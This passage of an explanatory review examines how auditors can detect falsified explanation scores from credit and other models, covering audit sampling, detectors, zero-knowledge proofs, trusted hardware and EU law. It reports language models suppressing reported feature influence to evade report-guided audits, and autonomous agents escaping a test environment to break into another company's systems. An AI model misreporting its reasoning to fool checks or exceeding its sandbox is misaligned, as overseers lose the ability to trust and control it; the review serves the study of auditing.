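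It is simpler for the auditor to draw the sample. The bank fixes a numbered list of its customers, the auditor picks the numbers at random, and the bank hands over those rows. The auditor still sees some customers' data, but no more than if the bank had picked a sample of the same size. The main thing left to verify is that the list is complete.

### Which scores should the auditor check?

Few auditors can recompute every score for every customer, so most have to choose which scores to check. If they check only the features that the provider reports as most important, they will never check a feature with a reported score of zero.

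Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, published in October. A language model answers a question and reports, for each feature of the input, a number between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the answer. The auditor replaces a feature *n* times and counts how often the answer changes. The true influence Δ is the probability of a change, and the model loses points for the squared difference between its report *p* and the auditor's estimate. Its expected loss on a feature that the auditor checks is

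$$(p-\Delta)^2+\frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

The first term is zero for a truthful report, but the second remains because the auditor's estimate is noisy. Suppose that half of all replacements change the answer and the auditor tries three. The estimate can be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 but never ½, so a truthful report of ½ always incurs a penalty, 0.083 on average. If the auditor checks features in proportion to their reported influence, those reported as 0 are never checked and incur no penalty. Falsely reporting 0 therefore results in a lower penalty than reporting the truth, even though the scoring rule itself rewards accuracy.

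Paying a bonus for every feature reported doesn't solve this. A simulated agent that maximised its points responded by assigning an influence of about 0.39 to features that had none. What does work is choosing some checks without looking at the report. Zhang and colleagues reserve a fraction α of the budget of *k* checks for this and spread it evenly over the *m* features. The expected number of checks on feature *j* is then

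$$\sigma_j=\alpha\,\frac{k}{m}+(1-\alpha)\,k\,\frac{p_j}{\sum_l p_l}$$

When all checks followed the report, the simulated agent reported 63.1% of features truthfully and set the other 36.9% to zero. When none did, it reported all features truthfully. With α at 10%, it reported about 98% of them truthfully.

The researchers also tested five commercial language models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek. They used 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: BBQ (questions about people with different demographic traits), GSM8K (arithmetic problems), and HotpotQA and StrategyQA (questions that require combining several facts). With three replacements per feature, this took about 70,000 model calls. The models then chose from a menu of truthful and distorted reports. When the menu included the expected payoff of each report, they nearly always chose to suppress influence under proportional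 checks and to tell the truth under independent ones. When it gave only the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, so they didn't reliably work out the best strategy by themselves.

The theorem for the 10% rule compares truthful reporting only with reporting zero for everything. The simulations covered partial distortions, and truthful reporting did better there too. The experiments are about models that describe their own reasoning, whereas a bank that issues SHAP scores has staff who can work out what the auditor will look at. A bank that wants to hide its use of postcodes has a stronger motive than avoiding a noise penalty, so independent checks seem at least as necessary.

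Suppose the auditor can run 100 checks on a model with 20 features and chooses the feature at random for ten of them. The chance that at least one of the ten tests postcode is about 40%, compared with zero if every check follows the bank's report. Zhang and colleagues suggest that auditors could weight the independent checks towards features known to be critical or often under-reported. For a lender, these would include postcode and anything else that can stand in for ethnicity.

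### When the provider answers the auditor's queries

So far the auditor has had a copy of the model. Often the provider keeps the model and only answers queries, and it might give the auditor different answers from the ones customers get. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation, which reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer fraudulent advertisements than the public did.

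In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how hard it is to detect substituted answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers with five input features each. For half of the answers, a simulated developer reported the classifier's response to a different but similar input. They then tested whether a neural network detector could tell these answers from honest ones on classifiers it had not seen in training.

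The results are given as AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector that saw only the predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Using more than about 100 queries per model or a larger detector brought little further gain.

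Even with full access to the layers, the average was only about 0.69. The researchers acknowledge that better detectors may exist, and they looked only at substituted predictions, not at relevance scores. But the result still matters for recomputation, because SHAP and LIME calculate their scores from the answers to queries. An auditor who gets those answers from the provider can do every calculation correctly and still get a false score. An auditor with a copy of the model can detect a substituted answer by running the model once.

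The three researchers found, however, that seeing inside the model added little when the detector had to estimate its *fairness gap*, the difference between the model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger detector helped most with this task. An auditor checking whether a bank approves fewer people from one district can therefore rely on many predictions, but one who suspects false answers needs to see inside the model.

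Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the auditor's queries instead. In their *oblivious audit*, the provider and the auditor agree on a large set of inputs, and the provider records its model's predictions for all of them. The auditor then looks up a random part of these predictions through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading database entries without the owner learning which ones were read. The provider can't tailor its predictions to the audit because it doesn't know which ones the auditor will check.

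To catch false answers, the auditor also includes *k* inputs whose true predictions it already knows, for example because it obtained them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider has altered *m* of *n* answers and fails to recognise a known input with probability *q*, the chance of catching it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^k$$

Hiding the questions raises the chance of detection because the provider has to alter a larger share of its answers. Godinot and colleagues calculated this effect for a provider that wants to hide half of the difference between racial groups in COMPAS, a set of US records on reoffending. The provider has to change 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 in an oblivious one. With 50 known inputs, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90%. On a hate-speech data set whose smaller group made up only 8% of the inputs, it rose from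 1.5% to 2.8%, which is still close to useless. The method needs a large and representative set with enough members of each group.

An oblivious audit also protects only predictions, not relevance scores. A provider could answer every query honestly and still send applicants edited explanations. An auditor could try to recompute the scores from the hidden predictions, but the agreed set would have to include all the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME needs, which can be thousands for a single applicant.

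### What access does the law give?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

On the wording of the Act, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment moved the obligations for credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The recitals of the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), cite delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. But the amended *Article 113* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III,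 and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

A bank could still dispute this by arguing that no credit model counts as high-risk before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. Existing models may be exempt for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act covers high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

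Where the right under Article 86 applies, it gives the applicant an explanation but doesn't entitle anyone to run the model to check it. The article doesn't mention relevance scores. National market surveillance authorities have stronger powers. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they can obtain the documentation and data sets of high-risk systems and, under stricter conditions, the source code. The National Law Review reports that the European AI Office can now compel companies to provide information and can carry out inspections. The AI Office's powers cover certain systems built on general-purpose models and systems within very large online platforms and search engines, so a bank's own credit model would normally fall outside them.

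Independent auditors mostly depend on what the provider agrees to. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and an auditor under the same restriction could not recompute its relevance scores.

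## Can false scores be detected from decisions and explanations alone?

A consumer group could collect the letters the bank sent its customers. It would know each customer's data, the decision and the reported scores, but it couldn't run the model. It could detect some falsified scores from the letters, but others would be impossible to find this way.

### Lies that leave no contradiction

Schneider and colleagues use a consistent lie to prove that detection from decisions and explanations alone can be impossible. Suppose a provider's model tells cats from dogs. The provider reports every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, and attaches the truthful scores for the reported label. An honest provider whose model had learned from data with the two labels swapped would report the same decisions and scores. A detector receives the same material from both providers, so it cannot tell them apart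 without outside information about what a cat looks like.

This theorem is about false decisions, but Schneider and colleagues suggest that a similar one holds for false scores, and give reversed signs as an example. That example doesn't work for our bank if its decisions are true. The bank approves an applicant with three zeros and refuses one who has only a debt. With reversed signs, anyone with both letters could see a contradiction, because the bank would be telling the second applicant that the debt had raised a score that was already high enough for a loan.

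A more careful lie would survive. Suppose that approval takes 45 points and that the letters state only the decision and the scores. The bank reports scores as if it used the formula 50 + 20·income − 24·debt − 26·postcode:

| Applicant has | Points, real formula | Points, pretended formula | Decision under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 50 | 50 | approved |
| income | 70 | 70 | approved |
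| debt | 40 | 26 | refused |
| postcode | 20 | 24 | refused |
| income and debt | 60 | 46 | approved |
| income and postcode | 40 | 44 | refused |
| debt and postcode | 10 | 0 | refused |
| all three | 30 | 20 | refused |

A bank that really used the second formula would send the same letters, so no one could detect the lie from the letters alone, however many they compared. The applicant with all three features reads that the debt lowered the credit score by 24 points, when it lowered it by 10. The explanation fidelity is 0.61. If the letters also gave the credit score, the sum check would fail, because the reported scores add up to −30 and the applicant is only 20 points below the baseline.

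The decisions still limit what the bank can claim. It approves people with a good income and a debt, but refuses people with a good income and a bad postcode. In any formula that adds up the features, a bad postcode must therefore lower the score more than a debt does. The bank's earlier explanation of +20, −40 and 0 contradicts this, and the consumer group could prove it from other customers' letters.

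Such contradictions can be rare in real data. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that a single explanation can never expose a hidden criterion. Exposing it takes two people with the same permitted features but different decisions. They looked for such pairs in German credit data by swapping four sensitive features, such as age and sex, between customer profiles. Only 4.25% of the swaps changed a neural network's decision. At that rate, a tester needs about 106 swaps for a 99% chance of finding a contradiction. (The paper gives 160, which is the number for 99.9%.) A group that only collects letters can't swap features, and it will seldom find two real customers who match on the other 20.

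### Learning from labelled examples

A detector can get its outside knowledge from examples labelled as honest or false. Schneider and colleagues trained neural networks on such examples. For each text, the network received the words, a GradCAM score for every word and the reported class, and learned to recognise whether the decision, the scores or both were false.

Schneider and colleagues used film reviews, as in their experiment with people, and abstracts of scientific papers, which a model had sorted into seven fields. They falsified the scores by zeroing or by random noise, in varying strengths. For slight alterations, the detector's accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the alterations were strong enough, its accuracy exceeded 90% for every kind of falsification.

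People who label examples make mistakes, so the researchers also replaced up to 32% of the labels with wrong ones. Accuracy fell, but the detector often still did better than guessing. When the scores were distorted only by slight noise, the detector did little better than guessing even on its own training examples, so it had barely learned to recognise these distortions. A likely reason is that a word's truthful score varies from text to text, so a value that is 10% too high does not stand out.

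A larger network usually did better than a small one, except when the decision was false but the scores for the reported class were truthful. In that case, the detector could probably ignore the scores and check whether the text fitted the class, as a human reader would.

An accuracy of 90% is also less useful if false scores are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 letters contain false scores and the detector classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It flags 90 letters with false scores and 990 without, so only one in twelve flagged letters contains false scores.

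Getting the labels is the greater difficulty, because marking a score as false requires knowing the truthful one, which normally takes access to the model. An auditor without that access could falsify the scores of a different model, train the detector on them, and hope that the bank's model and alterations are similar. The experiments used the same kinds of alteration for training and testing, so they provide no evidence that this would work.

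### Comparing the provider with substitute models

Schneider and colleagues also devised two checks that need no labels. For both, the auditor trains *substitute models* to imitate the provider's reported decisions and then runs GradCAM on them. The resulting scores show what an honest provider with a similar model might have reported.

The *ConsistencyChecker* tests whether the provider's scores are outliers. The researchers trained 35 substitutes with two to six convolutional layers, each on a third, half or all of the data. They averaged the 35 scores for every word in every text, then calculated the mean squared difference between each substitute's scores and these averages over all words and texts. They did the same for the provider's scores. The provider's scores may be false if they are much further from the averages than the substitutes' scores typically are.

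The *UsefulnessChecker* tests whether the scores help to predict the decisions. The auditor trains one classifier on the provider's explanations and one on each substitute's explanations. If the classifier trained on the provider's explanations is unusually inaccurate, the provider's scores are suspect. The test measures decision fidelity, so it too can miss a consistent distortion, such as tripling every debt score.

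Both checks failed for weak alterations and worked fairly well for strong ones. They reliably detected every deceptive model that used random noise at *k* = 0.8, where a score can be up to 80% too high or too low. Below that, they missed at least the hardest case, though a model with less noise could still look suspicious. Detection required somewhat more noise for the scientific abstracts than for the film reviews. The outlier check was much better at detecting zeroing and reliably found even small omissions.

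Neither check can detect a false decision if the reported scores support it. The substitutes learn from the reported decisions, so if the provider has swapped two classes throughout, the substitutes reproduce the swap.

### How large does an alteration have to be?

The outlier check depends on the squared gap between a reported score and the substitutes' average. Let *a* be the truthful score of a word, *m* the average of the substitutes' scores for it, and *U* the random factor, which is uniform between −*k* and *k*. The reported score is (1 + U)a, and its gap is

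$$\bigl((1+U)a-m\bigr)^2=(a-m)^2+2Ua(a-m)+U^2a^2$$

The average of *U* is 0, so the middle term disappears. The average of *U*² is *k*²/3, which leaves

$$E\bigl[\text{gap}\bigr]=(a-m)^2+\frac{a^2k^2}{3}$$

The first term is the honest difference between the provider's model and the substitutes, and the second comes from the falsification. For a = 10 and m = 7, the gaps are:

| Reported score | Expected squared gap |
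|---|---|
| Truthful | 9 |
| Noise with k = 0.2 | 10.3 |
| Noise with k = 0.8 | 30.3 |
| Zeroed | 49 |

Suppose the substitutes' gaps average 9, with a standard deviation of 3. Noise of 0.2 shifts the provider's gap by less than half a standard deviation, too little for anyone to notice, while noise of 0.8 shifts it by seven standard deviations.

The printed algorithm has an error at this step. Its formula for the spread gives the standard error of the average, which for 35 substitutes is about six times smaller than the standard deviation. With that formula, an honest provider with a gap of 12 would seem to be six standard deviations from the average when it is only one away. The standard deviation is the right measure because an honest provider has one model, not an average of 35.

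Squaring also makes one large omission easier to find than several small ones. If the substitutes agree with the provider's truthful scores, zeroing one word with a score of 10 adds 100 to the sum of squared gaps. Zeroing two words with scores of 5 each adds only 25 + 25 = 50, although the explanation loses the same amount of relevance.

Averaging can also hide a single zeroed score. If an explanation has 50 features with a truthful gap of 9 each, zeroing one feature's score as in the table raises the average gap only from 9 to 9.8. An auditor who suspects that the bank is hiding the postcode should therefore calculate the gap for postcode alone.

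Zeroing can make a score look more normal. If *a* is 10 and *m* is 4, the truthful gap is 36 and the gap after zeroing is 16. Zeroing shrinks the gap whenever the provider's model relies on a feature more than twice as much as the average substitute does. A bank whose model relies unusually heavily on postcode might therefore look less suspicious after zeroing that feature's score.

### Honest models can disagree

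The outlier check assumes that models with the same decisions have similar truthful scores. The two loan formulas show that this assumption can be wrong, since an auditor who trains substitutes on the eight decisions could end up with either formula. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this situation *decision-basis multiplicity* and warns that differing scores are not conclusive evidence that two models work differently.

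It appears to be common for models to agree on their predictions but have different SHAP scores. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models that agreed on their predictions, using 24 data sets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. In one example, a tree-based model and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the most important feature is prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the regression.

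Models of the same type agreed much more closely than models of different types. Thackshanaramana attributes this to interactions between features. Suppose that education raises income only for people with work experience. A tree can represent this, but a linear model has to spread the effect over education, experience and anything correlated with them. According to a theorem in the paper, more data will not close the gap between trees and linear models if the real relationship contains such an interaction.

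An auditor who uses trees to imitate a bank's logistic regression could therefore accuse an honest bank. Including several types of model among the substitutes reduces this risk, but it also widens the range of scores that count as normal, so more false scores fall within it. Schneider and colleagues found the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Detection was easier when their substitutes differed only in training data, not in design. But a narrow group of substitutes is fair only if the auditor has guessed the provider's design correctly. Schneider and colleagues tested only variants of one convolutional network from 2014, so they did not measure how often the check would flag an honest provider with a different type of model.

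The experiments also covered only GradCAM, which always gives the same scores for the same network and input. LIME's random sampling would add to the differences between honest models, making slight alterations even harder to find. With SHAP, the auditor would also have to guess the background data. If 40% of the bank's background applicants live in the marked-down district, the truthful postcode score is −18, but an auditor who assumes 20% gets −24 even from a perfect copy of the model. All the substitutes would be wrong by about the same amount, so the honest bank would be the outlier. But SHAP also offers the sum check, which GradCAM lacks, so the experiments don't show whether the checks would work better or worse for SHAP overall.

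Model size is another obstacle. Training 35 small text classifiers takes little compute, but most outsiders lack the resources to imitate a current large language model 35 times, and a few thousand collected answers would not be enough data to do it.

### Are there enough similar customers?

A LIME score describes how the model treats people similar to one customer, so outsiders could test the score on those people without training substitute models. If LIME's linear approximation predicts that they get the loan but the bank refuses most of them, the approximation is wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many customers such a test needs.

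In this setting, an explanation consists of a region around the customer and a simple rule for the decisions in that region. Its error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule wrongly predicts the decision. The auditor receives a random sample of *n* customers with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate how many explanations have an error above a limit γ. The crucial quantity is the *locality* λ, the share of the population in the smallest region.

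Their main theorem is a lower bound on *n*. For every auditor, there is a model and a set of explanations with locality λ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third if

$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants, and ε is the larger of two tolerances, one for the error limit and one for the estimated share. When ε is small, the required number of customers grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

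Small regions are hard to audit because the sample contains too few neighbours. If a region contains 1% of the population, a sample of 10,000 customers includes about 100 people from it, enough to estimate an error of 10% to within a few percentage points. If the region contains one person in a million, the sample will probably include nobody from it except the customer whose explanation the auditor wants to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an auditing method for which the amount of data required grows in proportion to 1/λ, so an audit is feasible when regions are large.

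The theorem requires tolerances below 1/48, an error limit below one third, and a λ smaller than the square of the second tolerance. The data must also be continuous in at least one feature at every point, so that the chance of seeing exactly the same value twice is zero. Body weight qualifies if the scale is precise enough. The loan example doesn't qualify, because its three features allow only eight kinds of applicant and a large bank has many customers of each kind.

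The size of the regions in practice is less certain. The paper's example places the data on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, with one decision on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. Any linear explanation that applies to a ball-shaped region around a point on the outer sphere either has an error of at least one sixth or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that is one person in 1.2 billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that the regions must also be extremely small for real images, but they did not measure them. They think tables with few features can be audited when the explanations are *anchors*, simple rules that hold for as many people as possible, such as "income above €40,000 and no debt".

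They conclude that groups of users "are never in the position to audit explanations", but their theorem shows only that every auditor fails on some model. A real bank's model may be far more regular than that one. The outlier check of Schneider and colleagues can succeed despite the theorem because it assumes that the provider's model resembles the substitutes, whereas the theorem allows decisions that vary arbitrarily from one region to the next.

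Passing the neighbour test would not prove that a score is correct either, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that it is only a minimum requirement. The pretended loan formula predicts every neighbour's decision correctly, but its scores are false. An unaltered LIME line can also fit badly because the model is curved. For this test, the auditor also needs the line's intercept and the region's boundaries, which a list of scores does not include.

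*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) supports the negative result for anchors. It shows that the amount of data needed depends on how many separate neighbourhoods there are. If there are many small neighbourhoods that don't overlap, the task takes a lot of data or is impossible. It can be hard even for someone who knows the model completely, because the accuracy of a rule such as "people like you get the loan" also depends on how many people of each kind there are. An auditor who has the model therefore still needs data about the bank's customers.

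### What would make a SHAP score checkable?

SHAP is outside the framework of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, because a SHAP score doesn't come with a region. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, a 2025 follow-up by von Luxburg, Günther, Szabados and colleagues, covers SHAP with a different approach. It compares all the models that would give this customer the reported decision with the subset that would also give the reported scores. An explanation is *informative* if the subset is less able than the full set to produce arbitrary decisions for other people.

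For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP explanations are never informative in this sense. A customer's SHAP scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for people, real or artificial, who share at least one exact value with that customer. If all features are continuous, no two real customers share an exact value. A deep enough tree can then give every other customer any decision and still produce the same scores for this one, so those decisions can't contradict the scores. The proof covers one explanation at a time and doesn't rule out that a large collection of explanations reveals more.

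SHAP scores are informative for trees with limited depth, because a tree with few branches can't treat every customer separately. This is less reassuring when a lender adds up hundreds of shallow trees, since the sum can be as complex as one very deep tree.

Günther and colleagues conclude that providers should disclose more than the scores. A provider could state that its model is simple, for example by giving the maximum depth of its decision tree. It could also guarantee that explanations change only slowly within a stated distance of the customer. The researchers prove that this guarantee makes an explanation informative for one gradient-based method. Outsiders could test the guarantee by comparing the letters of two very similar customers, since a large difference between the scores would violate it. They can't test a stated depth this way, because a deep tree can make the same decisions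 as a shallow one for every customer whose letter they have.

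## Can a provider prove that a score was computed honestly?

A bank may refuse to show anyone its model but still want applicants to trust their scores. Bordt and colleagues think explanations cannot justify that trust when the bank's interests conflict with the applicants', because the bank can choose the explanation algorithm, its settings, the reference data and even the model to suit itself. They also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly.

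Yadav and colleagues built ExpProof for people who can't query the model, such as a bank's applicants. It uses cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to let the bank prove that it correctly ran a stated version of LIME on its model, while keeping the model secret.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A *commitment* is a short string of characters that the bank computes from its model and publishes. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the bank can't find a second model that matches it. A simple way to make a commitment is to add a long random number to the model file and put both through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string that nobody knows how to obtain from a different file. If the bank has committed to the loan formula's four numbers (50, 20, −10 and −30), it can later publish them with the random number, and anyone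 can recompute the string and check that it matches the published one.

Opening the envelope like this reveals the model. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the bank keep the envelope closed. The party with the secret, the *prover*, convinces a *verifier* that the secret meets some condition without revealing anything else about it. In a common illustration, the prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, swaps them or not, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who sees no difference has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After enough correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ but hasn't learned which ball is red.

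ExpProof's proofs are short files that can be checked without exchanging messages with the bank. The bank's software translates the whole calculation into equations between whole numbers and encodes them so that a single false step makes the equations fail at almost every point that could be tested. Checking a few random points will therefore always accept an honest calculation and has only a negligible chance of accepting a false one.

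### What ExpProof proves

Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes commitments to its model's weights and to a secret random number. The model's architecture, such as the number of layers, is public. LIME's settings can be public too, or the bank can commit to them. Each applicant then receives a decision, LIME scores and a proof.

The proof shows that the committed weights produce both the reported decision and the model's output on every variation that LIME uses. This blocks *model swapping*, where a bank decides with one model and explains another. A bank that decides with the real loan formula could not explain the decision with the substitute 50 + 20·income − 40·debt, which omits the postcode. If it committed to the substitute from the start, the proved result for someone with only a bad postcode would be 50 points, enough for a loan, and the bank could not refuse that person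 without contradicting its own proof. This requires everyone to check against the same published commitment, since a bank could use a different formula for each applicant if it gave each one a private commitment.

A bank could also try many seeds to choose LIME's random variations. ExpProof guards against this by having both sides supply part of the seed. The applicant sends a random number with the application, and the seed is the sum of this number and one the bank has already committed to. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 99 and then start again at 0. If the bank has committed to 37 and the applicant sends 81, the seed is 18. If a seed of 50 would give postcode a milder score, the bank would have had to commit to 69 before it knew the applicant's number. The protection is lost if the bank's own website picks the applicant's number.

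The bank could still edit the coefficients after fitting them. Proving every step of the search for the best fit would be expensive, so ExpProof has the bank prove only that no other fit is noticeably better. Suppose that postcode is the only feature and that its score *w* has to minimise an error plus a penalty:

$$\text{cost}(w)=\tfrac12(w+30)^2+|w|$$

The best score is −29, at a cost of 29.5. To prove this, the bank supplies a second number *u* between −1 and 1. For any such *u*, |w| is at least −uw, and therefore

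$$\text{cost}(w)\;\ge\;\tfrac12(w+30)^2-uw\;\ge\;30u-\tfrac12u^2$$

The last step holds because the middle expression is smallest at w = u − 30. With u = 1 the bound is 29.5, so no score can have a lower cost, and −29 is the best score because it reaches this bound. The verifier needs two short calculations and no search. The *duality gap* is the cost of the reported score minus the bound. If the bank reports 0, the cost is 450, and no permitted *u* brings the gap below 420.5.

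With many features and *n* variations, the bank supplies a list of numbers *v* in place of *u*, and the gap becomes

$$\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{2n}\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i|w_i|\Bigr]-\Bigl[-\tfrac n2\lVert v\rVert^2-v^{\top}y\Bigr]$$

Here *X* contains the variations, *y* contains the model's outputs on them, and α is the strength of the penalty. Every entry of *Xᵀv* must lie between −α and α. ExpProof accepts a small gap because its proofs use whole numbers, which slightly rounds the fit.

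That tolerance applies to the cost, not the score. In the example with one feature, a negative score that is *d* points off adds ½d² to the cost. With a tolerance of 0.5, the bank could report anything from −30 to −28, while a tolerance of 0.005 would limit it to between −29.1 and −28.9. Whoever approves the settings therefore has to check the tolerance too. Finally, the bank proves that the features it lists are the ones with the largest coefficients, so it can't replace postcode with a weaker feature.

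### What the proofs cost

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public data sets, the Adult income data set with 14 features and two credit data sets with 20 and 23 features. They trained neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests of five or six trees. LIME used 300 variations per person and reported five features. They averaged the results over 50 people.

Yadav and colleagues compared four versions of LIME, which drew the variations from either a uniform or a normal distribution and either weighted them by distance or treated them equally. They measured quality by counting how often the linear fit and the model agreed on 1,000 points near the applicant. Unlike explanation fidelity, this measures how well LIME describes the model. The four versions did about equally well, so leaving out the distance weights reduced the computation needed for the proofs with no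 visible loss of quality. The normal distribution required more computation than the uniform one but did slightly better on the data set with 23 features. They favour the normal distribution with equal weights.

They also built BorderLIME, for applicants so far from the decision boundary that nearly all their variations get the same decision. It moves away from the applicant in several random directions until the decision flips, and runs LIME at the closest point where that happens. Its fits agreed with the model at least as often as those of standard LIME, and sometimes more often, but the proofs took about four times as long:

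| Model and algorithm | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.40 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.30 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.20 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.25 KB |

These figures are for the favoured version. Across all four standard versions, a proof for a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and its size was at most about 13 KB.

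The bank does most of the computing, as it should. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 decisions a day would occupy the researchers' 64-processor server for about 20 hours. But these networks have fewer than a thousand weights, and a lender with a much larger model would have to prove a much larger calculation 300 times.

Three hundred variations is also a small sample. For the curve z³ between −2 and 2, the standard error of the score is about 0.07, four times as large as with 5,000 variations. The joint seed stops the bank from choosing the error, but the applicant still gets a noisier score. In the researchers' tests, the fits agreed better with the models when 5,000 variations were used, but the bank would have to prove the model's output on all of them.

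### SHAP and GradCAM

No published system appears to prove that a hidden model's SHAP scores were computed honestly. Among the nearest work, *ZK-Value* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs for Shapley values, but its values measure how much each training example is worth, not how much each feature counted in a decision. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates exact SHAP scores for neural networks, or bounds guaranteed to contain them. This helps someone who has the network, but not an applicant who has to take the bank's word for the scores.

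Nothing rules out such a system in principle. Exact SHAP is simpler than LIME in one respect, because it only adds up weighted differences and doesn't have to find a best fit. The problem is the number of model runs. With 100 background applicants and ten features, exact SHAP takes up to 102,400 runs, whereas ExpProof proves about 300. KernelSHAP would need fewer runs than exact SHAP. The bank would also have to commit to its customer list. A joint seed could then pick the background rows, so the bank couldn't hand-pick them.

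*Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) uses Score-CAM for heat maps because proving GradCAM's gradients takes a lot of computation. Score-CAM masks the image with each activation map in turn and weights the map by how much the model's score changes. The paper's application pays landowners for keeping trees alive. A network compares two satellite photographs of the land, and if the owner disputes the result, a jury can ask for a heat map with a proof.

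The test used a network with only 463 parameters and three activation maps. Computing a heat map took about 4 seconds, but combining the separate proofs into one took 7,950 seconds of processor time, more than two hours, and required a 35 GB key file. Verification took about half a second. The researchers calculated that the proof would save computing time overall only with at least about 2,250 jurors, since each could otherwise recompute the map in 4 seconds.

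The proof also does not cover the provider's extraction of the activation maps. The verifier checks only that the maps match a hash recorded earlier, so a provider that recorded a hash of false maps would apparently pass unless someone with access to the network recomputed them.

### Trusted hardware and signed logs

A bank can avoid this overhead by asking applicants to trust a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read or interfere with. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded, then signs the hash and the program's result with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the hash with that of the agreed program. According to *ZK-SR117* (2026), this is the main way the industry now proves compliance without revealing data.

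Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used such chips to sign statements about models, including one that ties a particular output to a particular input and model. They suggest that a similar statement could show that an explanation came from the same run, but they did not build it. Since the chip runs ordinary software, the method should work for LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, including any gradient calculations. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the chip runs an auditor's program on a confidential model and signs a result tied to the hashes of both. An auditor could recompute SHAP scores this way without seeing the model.

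Users then have to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a way into the protected area. A signature also doesn't show how many times the bank ran the program. The bank could run LIME with 50 seeds and publish the result it liked best, with a genuine signature. Trusted hardware therefore needs a joint seed, as ExpProof does.

Logging scores costs even less. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that checks company payments for fraud and records each fraud score, with the five strongest SHAP features, on a blockchain before anyone can approve the payment. At April 2026 prices, this typically cost less than a cent per payment. Nobody can change the scores afterwards, and Wang argues that recording them together with the decision prevents "explanation shopping" (generating several explanations and keeping the best). But the model runs outside the blockchain, and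 Wang concedes that someone who controls the server could fabricate an explanation before it is recorded. That person could also generate several explanations and record only the best.

A log therefore can't show that a score is truthful, but it does preserve evidence of what was reported. A bank that has signed and logged a postcode score of 0 can't later tell an auditor that it reported −30. Someone other than the bank has to run a simple signed log, because the bank could leave entries out of its own.

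### What a valid proof leaves open

ExpProof addresses part of the objection from Bordt and colleagues. It proves that the scores are truthful for the committed model and settings, so the bank can no longer adjust the explanation to suit each applicant. It is not meant to find the one true reason for a decision.

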